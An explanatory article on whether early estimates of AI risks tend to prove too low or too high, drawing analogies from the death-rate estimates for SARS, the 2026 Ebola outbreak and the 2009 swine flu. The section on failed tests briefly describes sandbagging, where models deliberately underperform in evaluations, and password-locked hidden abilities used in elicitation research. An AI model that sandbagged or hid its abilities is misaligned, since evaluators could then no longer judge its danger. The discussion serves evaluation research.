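# Do early estimates of AI risks prove too low or too high?

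## What an early risk estimate is and how it can move

An early risk estimate is the first published assessment of how severe a danger is, made while testing methods and data are still immature. Health authorities make one in almost every outbreak of a new disease, usually as a case fatality ratio (CFR), which is deaths divided by identified cases. The estimate often changes considerably. In June 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) put the ratio for an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at 17.7% in *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and a WHO bulletin of October 2026 put it at 48.2%. In the 2009 swine flu pandemic, the first ratios were too high because authorities recorded severe cases more readily than mild ones. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues, 2015) describes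 this bias.

AI developers, governments and outside researchers now issue first assessments of other dangers, including hacking, help with biological weapons, AI-written propaganda and software work that AI does without supervision. These assessments change too. A careful reader should adjust each new one upward if first assessments tend to be too low, or downward if they tend to be too high. Drift is the movement of later estimates, up or down, from the first estimate of the same quantity. It is hard to identify largely because people use "risk" for several quantities at once.

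### Four quantities behind the word "risk"

An AI risk estimate may describe what a model can do, how much it helps people, how likely misuse or an accident is, or how much harm results. Ability is the easiest to test before release because testers can give the model a set of tasks and count the successes.

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other means open to them. The term covers both good and bad uses, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out, though safety researchers mostly have weapons and crime in mind. For harmful uses, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines uplift as the advantage a determined user gains over public documents, search engines and ordinary software. To measure it, researchers have one group attempt a task with the AI system and another attempt it without, then compare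 the results. Such studies are scarce, and according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, the existing ones, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, suffer from small samples, missing control groups and methods too different to compare.

Most people outside the field use "risk" to mean likelihood and harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Ability and uplift are at most factors in risk under this definition.

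Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack as the product of the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Nine security experts estimated how AI with a given test score would change each factor for one type of attack, and language models standing in for experts did so more widely. With the AI systems of 2025, the estimated total rose in seven of nine scenarios, but the same ability brought no increase in the other two. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The human experts disagreed far more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed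 one, but the factors they disagreed about most are also the furthest from what a test of a model can measure.

Even for a single model, the risk estimate can depend on what is tested. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, distinguishes between what a model knows, how well it refuses and how harmful its answers are when it does answer. A test of knowledge overstates the risk if the model knows hazardous facts but withholds them. Another model may refuse most requests but give usable instructions in the few it accepts.

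A hypothetical example shows how much these quantities can diverge. Suppose amateur criminals use an AI model to break into the booking systems of small hotels, and a better model replaces it after a year. Free hacking tools improve over the same year, so amateurs without the model begin to catch up. The developer closes suspicious accounts, and attempts fall from 1,000 to 500. The hotels move their guest records into larger shared systems, and the cost of a break-in rises from $50,000 to $200,000.

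| | First year | Second year | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: test break-ins the model completes | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | up |
| Amateurs' success rate without the model | 2% | 5% | |
| Amateurs' success rate with the model | 6% | 8% | |
| Uplift: the difference between those rates | 4 points | 3 points | down |
| Likelihood: successful break-ins in the year | 60 | 40 | down |
| Harm: total cost in the year | $3 million | $8 million | up |

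The cost due to the model, which excludes break-ins that the same attempts would have produced without it, still rises from $2 million to $3 million. A newspaper could correctly report either that the danger had grown or that it had shrunk.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

A test score depends on both the model and how testers set it up. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another.

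Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, retry and work in many steps. Without scaffolding, a model given a faulty program can only write a reply about it. With scaffolding, it can run the program, read the error message, change a line and run it again. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on a smaller set of examples, here to bring out a particular ability. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do with better elicitation. This gap can be large. The Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training would.

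Testers rarely know how large the gap is, because they do not know the model's true ability. *The Elicitation Game* avoids this problem by testing models in which the experimenters had deliberately hidden an ability behind a password. On multiple-choice questions, suitable prompts brought out the ability without the password, but directly adjusting the model's internal activity did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning worked against the most robust form of hiding, and *The Elicitation Game* recommends it as the preferred method when testers have the necessary access. The result shows that reasonable methods can miss an ability completely, but because the password is an artificial obstacle, it does not show how much they miss in ordinary models.

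How hard testers should try to bring out a model's capabilities depends on who might misuse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer 50% on this point. The developer's policy lists prompting, fine-tuning and tool use as ways to avoid underestimating a model, but does not connect them to the effort attackers would make.

### What failed and passed tests establish

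In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that the testers' methods did not get the result. Another prompt, better scaffolding or some fine-tuning may still get it. In one of their examples, new scaffolding raised the share of a class of software flaws that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited from 5% to 71%.

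A model's ability is the best performance that any method could get from it, so the best performance testers have gotten so far is a lower bound on that ability. Trying another method can raise the testers' best result or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. An estimate of ability that changes only through better elicitation can therefore only go up.

This holds as long as the successes are genuine. Bengio and colleagues note that models can answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using shortcuts, and that scores are inflated when test questions have leaked into the training data. In those cases *S* is too high, and a better test lowers it.

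When testers fail to get a model to do something, their failure is still some evidence that others will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that, for misuse, testers need to find only what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it could do. If a well-equipped team that can fine-tune the model still fails, amateurs will probably fail too. That reasoning is weaker for a state's hackers, and it no longer holds once anyone can download the model, because attackers then have much the same means as the testers. Models may also perform below their ability in a test, which is called sandbagging and which researchers have observed in experiments. Barnett and Thiergart write that fine-tuning might overcome sandbagging where people can supply training examples, as they can for known software flaws, but not where the ability exceeds what people can do or is of a kind they have not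 yet discovered.

A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability is not necessarily dangerous in the real world, because test tasks only approximate real ones and skill carries over unevenly. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. Most of its tasks concern software. In January, METR (2026) reported that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but that horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. Bengio and colleagues describe a medical study in which models with strong test scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Models can also do better in real settings than in tests, because they have more freedom there, so tests can either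 overestimate or underestimate ability. Even when a model has a dangerous ability, harm still requires a person who wants to cause it, a model that does not refuse and a target with weak defences.

### Why a later number differs from the first

A later risk estimate may differ from an early one because measurement improved, the risk itself changed or its definition changed, but only better measurement corrects the early estimate.

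METR's time horizons show how better measurement can change estimates for the same models. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 existing models on an improved set of tasks, which had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. Each model's estimate changed somewhat. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20% and those for older models by less. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, later recalculated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

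On a graph, a real change looks similar to the correction of an earlier error. In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, Opus 4.6, came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and reached about twelve hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) was admitting to a forecast that had allowed too little for new models, not to a misreading of Opus 4.5. Likelihood and harm can also change while a model stays the same, if more criminals start using it or the targets improve their defences.

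Scaffolding makes it harder to separate better measurement from real change. If researchers build a better scaffold and an old model does more with it, the model already had the ability and the early estimate was too low, so the difference counts as better measurement. But once a company ships that scaffold, its customers have a stronger product, and any additional harm from then on is real change. Fine-tuning is even harder to classify, because with enough new training a model learns to do things it could not do before.

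The remaining cause is a changed definition, which has long troubled epidemiologists. Lipsitch and colleagues explain that a "case" may be anyone with evidence of infection, anyone infected who has certain symptoms, or anyone with a laboratory-confirmed infection. The same outbreak, with the same number of deaths, has a different ratio of deaths to cases under each definition.

In AI risk estimates, the baseline for measuring uplift often varies. Studies commonly compare a model with internet search, but a developer could instead compare it with models already on the market, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that this can hide a growing risk. For example, if each of five successive models makes people 10% better at a task than the model before it, each comparison shows only a 10% gain, but people using the fifth model do 61% better than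 they did at the start (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). Developers' safety frameworks also define risk tiers and thresholds differently, according to Bengio and colleagues, so two "high risk" ratings may not mean the same thing.

In practice, these causes occur together. The twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end is barely above the estimate for the model that Opus 4.6 replaced. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also at METR, were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Separating real change from measurement error is therefore partly guesswork for the newest models.

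### What would count as a systematic drift

A drift in estimates is systematic if it goes in the same direction across cases that nobody picked for their outcome. Picking cases by outcome can make first estimates look consistently too low or consistently too high. Early death rate estimates were too low for SARS and Ebola and too high for swine flu and COVID-19. This split is even only because the four cases were chosen as familiar examples of each error, so they can be used to study how an estimate goes wrong but not to count how often estimates err in each direction.

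Having only a few estimates also makes it harder to tell whether early ones tend to be too low or too high. If four independent estimates were each as likely to move up as down, all four would still move in the same direction one time in eight. Estimates for four AI dangers are not independent, because they all concern the same few models, and a new scaffold that raises scores in hacking may well raise them in other software work.

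The choice of which estimates to recheck is also biased. Researchers who suspect that a model can do more than its first test showed have a reason to test it again, and a result worth publishing if they are right. If everyone believes a model's low score and the model has gone out of use, probably nobody will recheck it. Published corrections may therefore raise estimates of ability more often than they lower them, even where the first estimates were too high at least as often as too low. A fair count would have to include the first estimates that were checked and found to be about right.

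## SARS in 2003 and Ebola in 2026: death rates that first looked too low

Epidemiologists calculate the crude case fatality ratio (CFR) by dividing deaths so far by identified cases. While an outbreak is growing, this figure tends to be too low because the case count includes people who will die of the disease but have not died yet. Epidemiologists call this error delay bias. The crude CFR more than tripled during the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, and it has more than tripled during the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Delay explains the Hong Kong rise well. Other causes probably contributed to the Ebola rise too, but their share is uncertain.

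### How delay lowers a death rate

Suppose a disease kills 30% of identified patients, and health authorities record each death exactly three weeks after they record the case. Cases double every two weeks. If the authorities have recorded 100 cases today, in three weeks they will have recorded 30 deaths among those patients. But the case count will have doubled one and a half times, to 283. The crude CFR will then be 30 divided by 283, or 10.6%, when the true figure is 30%.

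The three-week lag and two-week doubling time here come from an example by Lipsitch and colleagues, who put the resulting error at a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. For a lag *L* and a doubling time *d*, cases double *L*/*d* times during the lag, so the crude CFR is too low by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). If cases doubled every six weeks, the same lag would make it too low by a factor of only about 1.4. If cases stopped growing, the error would disappear as the last deaths came in. The crude CFR should therefore rise as an outbreak slows, even if the disease stays equally deadly. The same arithmetic applies outside medicine, wherever people count a harm some time after its cause and the causes are multiplying.

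Real delays vary from patient to patient. *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues, 2009) gives a correction that allows for this. In its simplest version, delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common and a few are very long. The true CFR then equals the crude CFR multiplied by 1 + *rT*, where *T* is the mean delay in days and *r* is the daily growth rate of cases. The growth rate is 0.693/*d*, where *d* is the doubling time in days.

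With a mean delay of three weeks and a doubling time of two weeks, this version gives a factor of 2.0, compared with 2.8 for a fixed lag. The error is smaller because some patients die quickly. In a growing outbreak most patients are recent ones, and only the quick deaths among them can have happened yet. The gap between the two formulas widens as delays get longer. If the mean delay were 36 days and cases doubled every 10 days, the crude CFR would have to be multiplied by 12 for a fixed lag and by 3.5 for an exponential spread. The correction therefore requires knowing how the delays are spread as well as their average, and the spread is hard to estimate early in an outbreak of a new disease, when hardly anyone has died.

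### SARS in Hong Kong

SARS is a severe pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was new to medicine when it reached Hong Kong in early 2003. In *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis*, Thomas and Marks (2021) tested their method on that outbreak's case and death counts. On 17 April 2003, a month into the data, the crude case fatality ratio was 5.3%. By the end of the outbreak it was 17.0%, so the April figure, taken at face value, would have made SARS seem less than a third as deadly as it was.

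Correcting for the delay between first symptoms and death could in principle have given a much more accurate estimate earlier. Nishiura and colleagues made this correction in retrospect, using only cases and deaths up to 27 March and a mean delay of 35.9 days. They estimated a death rate of 18.1% (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 28.1%). The final rate in their data was 17.2%, or 302 deaths among 1,755 cases.

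Thomas and Marks call this match "likely fortuitous", for good reasons. The mean delay came from a study of Hong Kong patients up to 28 April, so nobody could have used it on 27 March. The correction also multiplies the crude CFR by a constant factor, which is right only while growth is steady, so it overshoots later. Nishiura and colleagues found that it also overshot in the first days. Their confidence interval of 10.5% to 28.1% accounts for the small number of deaths but treats the delay as known, so the real uncertainty in late March was wider.

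Thomas and Marks estimate the delay from the data instead of assuming one. They shift the curve of cumulative cases forward a day at a time until its shape matches that of the curve of cumulative deaths. The number of days shifted is the delay, and the height of the deaths curve divided by the height of the shifted cases curve is the CFR. For the whole Hong Kong outbreak, this gave a delay of 22 days and a CFR of 16.7%. With only the data available at the time, the method would have given a CFR between 12% and 17% from 17 April onward. The crude figure on 17 April was still 5.3%.

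The method fails while growth is purely exponential, and better curve-fitting cannot fix this. If cases double every 10 days, a disease that kills 10% of patients after 10 days produces the same curve of deaths as one that kills 20% after 20 days or 40% after 30 days. This is because cases double during each extra 10 days of delay, which cancels the doubling of the death rate. Researchers cannot distinguish these diseases from total counts of cases and deaths until growth slows. To get a better estimate in the first weeks, doctors have to follow individual patients until they recover or die, or researchers have to use the delay measured in an earlier outbreak.

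Researchers who follow individual patients may leave out everyone whose outcome is unknown and calculate the CFR only among those who have died or recovered. Lipsitch and colleagues warn that this estimate is biased if the severity of an illness affects whether the authorities learn its outcome. Early figures from the Ebola outbreak of 2026 show how misleading it can be. On 6 June, WHO (2026) counted 91 deaths and 12 recoveries among 515 confirmed cases. The crude CFR was 17.7%, but the CFR among patients with a known outcome was 88%.

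### Ebola in 2026

The Congolese health ministry declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026. The cause is Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire ebolavirus that caused the country's earlier large outbreaks. Bundibugyo virus has no approved vaccine or treatment. By the end of July this was the country's largest reported Ebola outbreak, and in November WHO (2026) still classed it as an international emergency.

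The series below combines running totals of laboratory-confirmed cases and deaths from four sources: WHO bulletins (2026); *Bundibugyo Virus Disease Outbreak* (Epistorm, 2026), a page kept by epidemic modellers at Northeastern University; *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026), a study of the official situation reports; and CIDRAP's *Quick takes*, a news column from the University of Minnesota.

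| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Confirmed deaths | Crude CFR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | 83 | 9 | 11% | WHO |
| 31 May | 330 | 49 | 15% | Epistorm |
| 13 June | 782 | 181 | 23% | Epistorm |
| 14 July | 2,073 | 796 | 38.4% | Mwenebitu and colleagues |
| Late July | 2,557 | 1,035 | 40% | CIDRAP |
| 7 September | 6,757 | 3,267 | 48.3% | WHO |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | 48.9% | WHO |
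| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 49.5% | WHO |

The ratio rose steeply until late summer and has barely moved since, but it may still change. On 2 December, 3,512 patients had recovered, which leaves 2,829 confirmed cases with no recorded outcome. Some of those patients will die, so the CFR for the cases known so far cannot fall below 49.5% unless the authorities reclassify deaths.

The first situation report, on 14 May, does not fit the pattern. It listed 8 confirmed cases and 4 deaths, a CFR of 50%. That nearly matches the December ratio, but the match is a coincidence, because with eight patients the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 78%. Still, whether the CFR seems to rise or fall can depend on which figure one treats as the first estimate. After 14 May, it fell by more than three quarters within a week and then climbed back.

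### How much of the rise was delay

Researchers could roughly estimate how far the crude CFR was too low because they had figures from earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks for the delay between first symptoms and death. In *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus*, McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues (2026) used a mean delay of 11.4 days, with a standard deviation of 5.4 days, and assumed in their main scenario that cases were doubling every 10 days. Under those assumptions, the crude CFR is too low by a factor of about 2.1, so the 31 May figure of 15% becomes 31%.

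By 7 September growth had slowed considerably. Confirmed cases had risen 17% in twelve days, a doubling time of about 54 days, and the same calculation gives a delay bias of only a factor of 1.15. The crude CFR rose by a factor of 3.3 between the two dates. The decline in delay bias accounts for a factor of 1.8, and something else must account for the remaining factor of 1.8. By this calculation, delay explains about half of the rise.

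The result depends heavily on the doubling time. McCabe and colleagues chose 10 days as a plausible figure for the epidemic, but confirmed cases were doubling every five days, rising from 83 to 330 in the ten days to 31 May. This was partly because laboratories were expanding and working through stored samples. With a five-day doubling time, the factor is 3.8, the corrected CFR for 31 May is 57%, and delay alone could explain the whole rise. That correction is probably too large, since many patients in the backlog had fallen ill weeks before, and some must already have died or recovered. Both calculations also assume that patients enter the count on the day their symptoms begin. Many enter it later, some only after death, which shortens the lag and reduces the bias.

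A second kind of delay came from confirming deaths that had already happened. Laboratories could confirm a living patient's infection with a fresh sample, but a death from before the outbreak's declaration needed an investigation. On 3 June the country had 381 confirmed cases and only 64 confirmed deaths, and McCabe and colleagues noted that deaths were harder to assess in retrospect. WHO said in its bulletin on the 6 June figures that the CFR was "likely an underestimation" because many early deaths were still under investigation. According to WHO, the authorities finished reconciling their records on 22 July and added a large batch of older cases and deaths. So part of the rise came from deaths that had happened before anyone published the first low figures.

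The cases and deaths added to the totals suggest that most of the change between the early and later figures had happened by the middle of July. Between 31 May and 13 June the authorities added 452 cases and 132 deaths, a ratio of 29%. The ratio of added deaths to added cases was 53% between 14 July and 7 September, and 50% between 7 September and 17 November. These ratios are not true CFRs, because some of the added deaths were among patients from an earlier period, but they should have kept rising if the disease had continued to become deadlier through the autumn.

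Little of the rise in the national CFR came from a shift in cases to North Kivu, where the CFR was higher. On 6 June the CFR was 15% in Ituri province, which had 94% of the cases, and 64% in North Kivu, which had only 25 cases. At the end of July Ituri still had 88% of the cases, and its own CFR had reached 41%.

### Missed cases and deaths outside treatment centres

The rest of the rise could come from counting errors or from a real increase in the chance of dying. Missing mild cases raises the CFR, which was the main error in the early figures for swine flu and COVID-19, while missing deaths lowers it. In this outbreak the authorities missed both cases and deaths, and for the first weeks it was unclear even whether the outbreak was larger or smaller than the official figures.

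In mid-May the DRC had 336 suspected cases and 88 deaths. In Imperial College London's *Imperial researchers estimate scale of Ebola outbreak in DRC* (2026), researchers estimated that 400 to 800 people had probably caught the disease, and possibly more than 1,000. By the end of the month suspected cases had risen to 906, with 223 suspected deaths. A few days later, suspected cases had fallen to 116. A WHO spokesman explained in RTÉ's *WHO says suspected Ebola cases drop as hundreds ruled out* (2026) that hundreds of people had turned out to have other diseases or just a fever. The health ministry had also taken suspected deaths off the list until investigators could determine whether Ebola had caused them.

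Confirmed cases were rising, and the models also suggested that early reports had not exaggerated the outbreak, although the suspected cases alone gave the impression that they had. McCabe and colleagues estimated between 280 and 2,520 cases as of 27 May. One of their two methods reverses the delay correction, using deaths and an assumed CFR to estimate cases. It starts from the 240 suspected and confirmed deaths, assumes that Ebola caused 30% of them, divides by a CFR of 33% from past outbreaks, and multiplies by the delay factor of 2.1, which gives about 450 cases. If the assumed CFR is too low, the estimate of cases is too high, and vice versa. With a CFR of 40%, the estimate drops to 372.

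The second method estimates the number of infections at home from the number of infected travellers found in neighbouring Uganda. *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic* (Kim, Mills and Donnelly, 2026) showed that the results depend heavily on assumptions about travel. Most trips across that border last less than a day, so an infected traveller would usually be home again before anyone detected the illness. Allowing for this raised one estimate from 460 cases to 2,515. However, the three travellers in the calculation had gone to Uganda for medical care, which breaks the method's assumption that sick and healthy people are equally likely to travel. Without them, the data gave only an upper limit of about 1,600. These models supported the view that there were undetected cases, but gave little indication of how many.

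WHO (2026) reported that by mid-June investigators had found that the virus had probably been spreading in some districts for several weeks before anyone there confirmed a case. In early October an epidemiologist at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention warned that an apparent fall in cases might partly reflect underreporting, because violence and local resistance were keeping teams out of several areas. According to the same briefing, covered by Mary Van Beusekom in CIDRAP's *DR Congo Ebola cases grow, deaths top 4,000*, the case fatality rate was 59.3% in North Kivu and 48.4% nationally. Teams probably miss more survivors than deaths in areas they cannot reach, which makes the rate look higher than it is.

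The first Bundibugyo outbreak, in Uganda in 2007, suggests the size of this effect. De Padua and Akhmetzhanov (2026), in *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007*, estimated that the authorities had missed about 15% of cases, and a later blood survey of survivors' close contacts suggested 21%. If the authorities in 2026 missed 15% of cases and no deaths, the CFR would fall from 49.5% to 42%. Conditions in eastern Congo are much worse than in that small outbreak, so the share of missed cases could be larger, but counting unrecorded deaths would raise the CFR again.

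Poor access to care could make the disease itself deadlier. According to WHO, 452 of the 720 deaths that the authorities recorded in the three weeks before 17 November happened outside treatment centres. WHO connects this with late detection and difficulty in getting care. By the end of July, 44 of the 151 health workers with confirmed infections had died, or 29%, compared with 44% of confirmed cases nationally. Their rate may have been lower because they got care sooner, or because hospitals tested staff with mild symptoms whom nobody would have tested in a village. Another 39 had neither died nor recovered, so the 29% could still rise.

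De Padua and Akhmetzhanov estimated that the CFR in the Ugandan outbreak fell from 31% to 25% after control measures began. The evidence is weak, since the outbreak had only 116 cases and their interval for the change runs from a large fall to almost none. If the effect is real, though, the CFR depends on the medical response as well as the virus. A poor response in 2026 would then have made that outbreak deadlier than its predecessors, and correcting for delay in May could not have revealed this.

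We cannot tell from the counts how much of the remaining rise came from missed survivors and how much from poor care. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how dangerous the virus is to a patient in a good hospital. It matters less to a forecaster, because both would have made the first figures too low as a guide to the later ones.

### What earlier outbreaks had shown

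A better estimate was available from the start. WHO reported a CFR of 11% on 21 May, and noted in the same bulletin that the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks had killed roughly 30% to 50% of patients. Linda Geddes's article for the vaccine alliance Gavi, *Just how deadly is Ebola?* (1 June 2026), warned that the figure of about 10% then circulating in the press could mislead readers, and gave about a third as the historical rate for this virus.

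Unlike the new data, the data from past outbreaks had no delay bias, because every patient had either died or survived. But the record covered only two outbreaks, with 175 confirmed and probable cases between them, and the published figures are inconsistent. WHO gives a CFR of 30% for 2007, but de Padua and Akhmetzhanov cite 39 deaths among 116 cases, which is 34%. For 2012, WHO gives 50%, but its own count of 34 deaths among 59 confirmed and probable cases is 58%.

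McCabe and colleagues settled on 33%, with an interval of 26% to 40%. That was about 16 percentage points too low, compared with more than 34 for the crude CFR of 31 May. Correcting the 31 May figure for delay, with a 10-day doubling time, gives 31%, which is very close to their estimate. A method based on old outbreaks and one based largely on new data would therefore have agreed at the end of May, and both would have been well below the December ratio. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it looks, because the correction used a delay estimated from the same old outbreaks, and neither method allowed for uncounted survivors or untreated patients on the scale of 2026.

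The choice of which past outbreaks to use was not obvious either. Geddes cites an average CFR of 54% across studies of Ebola outbreaks, most of them caused by Zaire ebolavirus. The previous outbreak in the country, also of that species, killed 70% of its 64 patients in 2025. The broad average of 54% turned out to be closer to the December ratio than the figure for outbreaks of the same virus, which were the narrowest group and the natural choice. That may be luck, or the conditions under which people fall ill in an Ebola outbreak may matter about as much as the species of virus. Any of the three figures would have been closer to the December ratio than the crude CFR from the first weeks. Doctors facing SARS in March 2003 had no past outbreaks of the same disease to consult.

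## Swine flu in 2009 and COVID-19: death rates that first looked too high

In the first weeks of swine flu in 2009 and COVID-19 in 2020, published death rates greatly overstated an infected person's risk of dying. Doctors first notice a new disease in people ill enough to go to hospital and miss many who have mild symptoms or none, an error called severe-case bias. With COVID-19, delay bias pushed the same rates down, so correcting only one of the two errors could make an estimate less accurate.

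### How missed infections raise a death rate

Suppose a virus infects 20,000 people in a city, hospitals identify 500 of them, and 10 die. The case fatality ratio (CFR), which is deaths divided by identified cases, is 10 divided by 500, or 2%. The infection fatality ratio (IFR), which is deaths divided by all infections, is 10 divided by 20,000, or 0.05%. Both figures are correct, but someone who catches the virus and takes the 2% as their own risk of dying overestimates it by a factor of 40.

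The size of the error depends on how completely the authorities count deaths as well as infections:

CFR = IFR × (share of deaths counted ÷ share of infections identified)

In the example, every death is counted but only 2.5% of infections are identified, so the case fatality rate (CFR) is 40 times the infection fatality rate (IFR), since 1 / 0.025 = 40. If another 10 people had died at home without a diagnosis, the CFR would still be 2%, but the IFR would be 0.1%, and the CFR would be only 20 times too high.

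Unlike delay bias, severe-case bias lasts until someone looks for the mild infections, and it can grow during an outbreak if laboratories stop testing people with mild symptoms. In Milwaukee, about 3% of confirmed swine flu cases were hospitalized in the period up to 20 May 2009, and 6% to 8% in the following weeks. In *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States*, Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues (2009) attributed the rise to less testing of mild cases, not to a change in the virus. The same error can arise outside medicine when people judge how harmful a kind of event usually is from only the cases harmful enough to be noticed.

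### Swine flu: from 2% to 0.02%

The swine flu virus, a new strain of influenza A (H1N1), was detected in Mexico and the United States in April 2009. On 2 May, WHO (2009) counted 397 confirmed cases and 16 deaths in Mexico, a crude CFR of 4.0%. The ratio fell to 2.7% by 13 May, based on figures in WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2009), and to 2.0% by 20 May, based on those in WHO's *Human infection with new influenza A (H1N1) virus* (2009). Over those 18 days, confirmed deaths rose almost fivefold, but confirmed cases rose more than ninefold. Delay bias alone would have raised the ratio, as it did for SARS.

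Epidemiologists first used the number of infected travellers found abroad to estimate undetected infections in Mexico, a method others later used for Ebola. They estimated that Mexico had about 23,000 infections by late April, with a range of 6,000 to 32,000 under different assumptions. Mexico then had 9 confirmed deaths and 92 suspected ones. Counting all 101 deaths gives a death rate of 0.4% among those infected, while counting only the confirmed deaths gives 0.04%. Uncertainty about which deaths to count therefore affected the estimated death rate more than uncertainty about the number of infections.

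By 10 July countries had reported nearly 100,000 cases and 429 deaths, and the crude global case fatality rate was around 0.5%. Garske, Legrand and colleagues (2009), in *Assessing the severity of the novel influenza A/H1N1 pandemic*, considered whether Mexico had a deadlier version of the virus or patients in poorer health, but thought it more likely that Mexican doctors were reporting mainly severe cases. They suspected a milder form of the same problem in the United States, where a larger share of known cases were in hospital than in Britain. In the same month Wilson and Baker (2009), in *The emerging influenza pandemic*, used four methods to estimate the death rate among people with symptoms in developed countries. The estimates ranged 150-fold, from 0.0004% to 0.06%, but all were far below the 0.4% for Mexico.

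Presanis and colleagues narrowed the range by estimating each step from symptoms to death separately. Surveys suggested that about half of people with flu symptoms saw a doctor. Data from Milwaukee suggested that 2.9% of those who saw a doctor went into hospital, and data from New York suggested that 2.7% of hospital patients died. Multiplying the three gives a death rate of about 0.04%, and deaths outside hospital add about 0.01%. The published estimate was that 0.048% of people with symptoms died, with a 95% interval of 0.026% to 0.096%.

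Their second method gave only 0.007%. It estimated the number of people with symptoms from a telephone survey in which about 12% of New Yorkers reported a flu-like illness. Such answers are unreliable. In the autumn of 2003, before the flu season had properly begun, 21% of New Yorkers reported such an illness. Presanis and colleagues therefore treated 0.007% as a lower bound and thought the truth probably lay between the two results.

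The broadest estimate came from *Estimating age-specific cumulative incidence for the 2009 influenza pandemic* (2013), in which Van Kerkhove, Hirve and colleagues pooled studies of antibodies in blood samples from 19 countries. In the 11 countries with samples from both before and after the first wave, about 24% of people had caught the virus, including almost half of those aged 5 to 19. Combined with estimates of deaths worldwide, this implied that about 0.02% of infections were fatal.

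| When | Deaths | Divided by | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | Confirmed, Mexico | Confirmed cases | 2.0% |
| Data to 30 April 2009 | Confirmed and suspected, Mexico | Infections estimated from travellers | 0.4% |
| December 2009 | Estimated, two US cities | People with symptoms | 0.048% (second method: 0.007%) |
| 2013 | Estimated, worldwide | Infections estimated from antibodies | 0.02% |

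The ratio fell by a factor of 100, but much of the fall came from changing the denominator. The 2% was a reasonable figure for confirmed cases in Mexico, and a later study of Mexican patients, *Impact of antiviral treatment and hospital admission delay on risk of death*, also found 2%. The December 2009 figure, 0.048%, is for people with symptoms. In a New Zealand survey, *Risk Factors and Immunity in a Nationally Representative Population*, 45% of people with antibodies recalled no symptoms. If the same was true in the United States, the December figure is equivalent to about 0.026% of all infections, close to the figure from 2013. The estimate had therefore nearly settled within eight months. The estimated ratio of deaths to all infections fell from 0.4% to 0.02%, a factor of 20, or less if many of Mexico's suspected deaths had other causes.

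The death rate calculated from confirmed cases worldwide was still too high when the pandemic ended in August 2010. By then, countries had reported fewer than a million cases and more than 18,449 deaths to WHO, a crude case fatality rate of over 1.8%. WHO had asked countries in 2009 to concentrate their testing on severe and fatal cases. If the virus infected 24% of the world's 6.8 billion people and killed 0.02% of those infected, there were about 1.6 billion infections and 330,000 deaths. Laboratories would then have confirmed about one in 18 deaths but fewer than one in 1,600 infections.

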